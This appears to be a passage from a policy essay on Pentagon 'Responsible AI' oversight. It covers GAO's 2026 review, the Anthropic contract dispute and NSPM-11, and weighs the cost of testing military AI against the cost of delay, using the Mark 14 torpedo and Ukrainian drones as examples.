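The Pentagon calls its approach to safe and trustworthy AI "Responsible AI". A 2021 memo set out six tenets for it, and a 2022 plan turned them into 64 pieces of work. On 14 October 2026, GAO published a review of the department's progress. The review supported faster adoption as long as the department acts responsibly, "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt" AI.

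By April 2026, 29 of the 64 pieces of work were unfinished. The division in charge had permission for ten posts, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation that began in August 2025, when the Pentagon moved its AI office down a level, from reporting to the deputy secretary to reporting to the under secretary for research.

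The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, because officials had other priorities. One of them was a toolkit for generative AI, so some of the time still went to safety. But during the gap, four parts of the department ran into problems that they thought the council could have helped with. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that the council still had no charter and "is at risk of lapsing again".

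GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department between June and August 2025 and asked each about one use of AI. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main answers:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Had the office identified risks in using the system in operations? | Six had, four hadn't |
| Will anyone monitor its outputs continuously after fielding? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
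| Did any of its requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |

In the first row, the four offices that found no risks are more worrying than those that found some, because identifying risks is part of an office's job. Some of the projects were at an early stage, though, and may have had little to examine.

The three offices that didn't know about monitoring matter most for the argument about speed, because learning from use requires someone to watch the results. Some offices also lacked the means to check. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified networks, and an Air Force respondent said suppliers wouldn't reveal enough about their data and models.

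GAO cautioned that ten hand-picked cases can't represent the whole department. The survey took place before the January strategy and the war against Iran, so it shows that the gaps are older than the strategy, but not whether the strategy or the war made oversight worse. In 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) had already found that the AI office was late with its policy and that the rest of the department was unclear about the office's role.

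The Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and deal with the staffing problem, but NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the department had done neither by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are not a department instruction. This means an office can ignore them without breaking a rule.

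### How Britain, NATO and China decide

Britain relies more on named individuals. JSP 936 makes senior officers answerable for responsible AI, so Parliament at least knows whom to question. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, but that phrase is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels". No British audit with figures like GAO's seems to be public.

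NATO approves software for its own headquarters, while each member decides on its own weapons. The allies agreed on six principles for military AI in 2021. One of them, governability, includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System about six months after setting out what it needed, and presented that speed as an achievement. It doesn't seem to have published error rates for the software.

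China's rules are public only in outline. A regulation on testing military equipment took effect in February 2022. According to the official summary, equipment goes through performance tests, operational tests, approval for fielding, and then further assessment in service. The sequence resembles the American one, but the summary doesn't cover what happens with a model that changes every month, or how often officials skip a step. NSPM-11 accuses America's competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and offers no evidence. The accusation may be true, but public documents aren't enough to confirm or refute it.

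### Can a supplier refuse?

The January strategy gave officials 180 days to put the words "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Anthropic refused changes that would have removed its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and contractors had to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes these coercive measures as unprecedented against a prominent American technology company. Anthropic went to court, and on 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, Bot Mutiny reported.

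Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets on their own, and that the law hasn't kept up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, that existing laws and policies set limits, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the armed forces use what they have bought.

The Pentagon has a good point about control. A company that can switch off a tool during a battle creates a vulnerability, whatever its motives. Its executives also don't answer to anyone soldiers or voters can remove, and they usually know little about the operation.

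Anthropic's case is stronger on reliability. Makers of ordinary equipment state operating limits all the time, and nobody thinks a jet engine's maker usurps command by stating a maximum temperature. The company that built the model also knows more about its failures than anyone else. Allowing "any lawful use" doesn't address reliability, because using a tool that works badly can be lawful. The argument about surveillance, however, is mostly about which uses are acceptable, and elected officials have the better claim to decide that.

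NSPM-11 largely settles the matter in the Pentagon's favour. It requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system the military relies on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore can't withdraw a model on its own, even over safety concerns. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

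The ban on unapproved changes helps safety, because an unannounced update could make earlier test results worthless. But it also forces a company that discovers a dangerous fault to wait for approval before repairing it.

Suppliers were never a dependable check. Anthropic's refusal depended on its willingness to lose a customer, and other companies' models were available on GenAI.mil. It would be more useful to require every supplier to disclose known failures and test results, and to leave the decision with an official who has to sign for it. NSPM-11 does not forbid that, but companies that have watched this dispute may hesitate to volunteer bad news.

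### What governments have agreed

International talks have produced no binding rule on when an AI system is ready. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*.

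A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, has lost the support of the United States and China. Both endorsed the first summit's statement, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither country signed the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, which 35 of the 85 countries present supported.

The United States and China have agreed on more when meeting alone. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*. The wording would matter a great deal, because even a person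 who approves 5,000 targets a day is "involved".

### What a month of delay costs

Supporters of speed argue that soldiers die because of delays, that rivals will field AI first, and that militaries learn more from use in the field than from trials. Critics reply that users lose trust in untested tools and that a flaw in shared software reaches every unit.

Waiting can get people killed. In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles because roadside bombs were killing troops in lighter ones. Large orders did not come until 2007. Money and priorities, rather than testing, caused most of the delay. When the Pentagon did hurry, it tested sample vehicles with explosives while factories were already building more.

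Nobody seems to have published how much of the delay in AI comes from testing. A new product can take 18 months, which includes contracts and security paperwork as well as tests. Cutting the number of testers could even lengthen the wait if projects have to queue for them.

Suppose that testing does cause the delay. Counting only lives, a test is worth the wait if

chance of a serious fault × extra deaths a month from the fault × months until users notice > lives the system saves a month × months of testing

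If a recogniser would save four soldiers a month, delaying it for a month of testing would mean four more deaths. Fielding it with a fault like the one in the update described earlier would mean 40 extra deaths a month. This comparison assumes that the test would find the fault, and it counts soldiers and civilians equally, which not every commander does.

| How long the fault goes unnoticed | Extra deaths | Chance of a fault above which a month's testing saves lives |
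|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4 | 100% |
| 1 month | 40 | 10% |
| 21 months | 840 | 0.5% |

The case for speed depends heavily on how quickly users would notice a fault. If everyone would notice it within three days, a month of testing can't save lives overall, even if the fault is certain to be there. But testing does save lives overall when a fault that would stay hidden for 21 months has a 1 in 200 chance of being there. Two wars show how much the time to notice a fault can vary.

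### Drones in Ukraine and the Mark 14 torpedo

Wood and Hamilton describe how militaries in Ukraine have adapted drones, software and electronic warfare within days. A pilot who loses the video feed to jamming knows it at once and can tell the workshop the same evening. The drone may have cost a few hundred dollars, and the next one can use another frequency.

A month of trials would make little sense here, partly because the results wouldn't last. American GPS-guided Excalibur shells did well when they first arrived in Ukraine. By the summer of 2023, Russia had learned to jam them and fewer than one in ten hit their targets, a rate that no test on an American range in 2021 could have predicted.

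The 21-month figure in the table comes from the Mark 14, the standard torpedo of US submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. It ran about ten feet (three metres) too deep. Its magnetic exploder, meant to go off under a ship's keel, often exploded early or not at all. Its contact exploder tended to jam when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. Torpedoes were expensive, so before the war the Navy had tested the Mark 14 with dummy warheads and never fired a live one at a hull.

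The crews quickly noticed that their torpedoes weren't sinking ships, but they didn't know why, and the bureau responsible for the weapon blamed their aim. Each fault also made the next one harder to find. In June 1942 officers in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net and proved that they ran too deep. The problem with the magnetic exploder became clear only after crews had corrected the depth, and the problem with the contact exploder became clear only after they had switched the magnetic one off. In tests in Hawaii in 1943, about seven in ten contact exploders failed on a square hit. The Navy had a working torpedo that autumn.

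At a failure rate of 70%, three live shots at an old hull before the war would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one dud. Detecting a fault this common doesn't take the thousands of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The Navy saved the price of a few torpedoes, but it took almost two years of war to learn what a week of test firing could have shown.

### Does use in the field teach more than trials?

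Both cases support the claim that use reveals failures that trials miss. Dummy warheads could not have exposed a bad exploder, and no trial reproduces an enemy who changes his jamming every few weeks. But learning from use also requires that the failure is visible, that someone records it, and that whoever can repair it believes the report. Ukrainian drone units often meet all three conditions. The American submariners could see the failure, but the bureau responsible for fixing it wouldn't listen to them.

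Targeting software is closer to the torpedo, and in one respect worse, because the crew may not notice its errors. Nothing appears on the screen when a recogniser misses a tank, and if it mistakes a farm tractor for a target, the crew may never learn what they hit. At Minab, if the leaked account is right, the analysts' 2019 note never reached the planners. GAO separately found that Pentagon policy doesn't require officials to collect lessons learned from buying AI, such as which contract terms on testing worked.

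Even a Ukrainian drone loses some of its advantage when software chooses the target in the last seconds. The pilot still sees that the drone hit something, but the video ends on impact, so the pilot may mistake a hit on the wrong target for a success.

The January strategy calls for feedback from operators "within days not years". That is a good aim, and it would justify considerable speed if the Pentagon met it. But the monitoring has to be in place before the software arrives, and three of the ten offices GAO reviewed didn't know whether theirs would be.

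### Do rivals win by fielding first?

The strategy treats military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that some US defence leaders have said the United States may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Rivals are clearly moving quickly, but it is less clear that the first to field a system gains a lasting advantage.

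The Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder was an advanced design, and the U.S. Navy kept it so secret that few crews had trained with it. Japan's torpedoes were also advanced, but they used a simpler contact exploder. The Japanese navy had tested them extensively, and they were sinking ships from the first day of the war. In Ukraine, an advantage may last only weeks before the other side copies or jams it, so being able to change quickly matters much more than being first once. That is a stronger reason to make tests faster, such as by automatically rerunning them on stored pictures, than to run fewer of them.

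Defence against drones is probably the strongest case for fielding a weapon quickly. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). If a counter-drone gun fails, people on the base find out within seconds, and having no gun may be worse than having a poor one. But the Patriot batteries of 2003 were also defensive, and they shot down friendly aircraft. A few days spent checking how the gun treats friendly drones would add little delay.

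### Trust and shared flaws

Users lose trust in tools that fail them. Some submarine captains secretly disabled the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder against orders. In 2024 the head of the American drone maker Skydio told the Wall Street Journal that US drones had a reputation in Ukraine for working less well than others, and Ukrainian units bought cheap Chinese ones instead. A few weeks of realistic jamming tests might prevent damage to a reputation that can take a company or an army years to repair.

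Loss of trust also protects people, because soldiers who distrust a bad tool stop using it. The captains were right to disable the exploder, for example. Fast fielding also doesn't always put users off, as the rapid spread of Maven and GenAI.mil shows. Automation bias seems a greater danger than distrust with that software.

The objection about shared flaws is weaker than it first appears. If 100 brigades use the same recogniser, a fault causes 100 times as many deaths, but so does a month's delay, so the percentages in the table stay the same. However, more people die in the worst month, and there may be no other system to fall back on. Every American submarine force had trouble with the Mark 14, and the Navy had no ready replacement for the torpedo. Fielding software in stages guards against both problems, as in the earlier example of the faulty update.

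Wood and Hamilton propose another way to save time, which is to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development instead of starting when the product is finished. The advisers would then notice a problem with the desert pictures while someone can still collect others. But companies could ignore the advice, and those with the worst products might be the least interested in it. Advisers who spend years with a company may also come to share its view of the product. The final review could be shorter under this proposal, but someone independent still has to carry it out.

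A 30-day limit allows time for some checks but not others. Engineers could rerun a new planning model on every stored test case within a day or two, and a few staffs could use it for three weeks in exercises with planted errors. A month is too short for a live trial of a weapon that picks its own targets, or for finding out how carefully analysts work after six months of routine. The Pentagon could keep its deadline for chatbots and planning tools and drop it for any software that can fire a weapon, a distinction missing from the January strategy.
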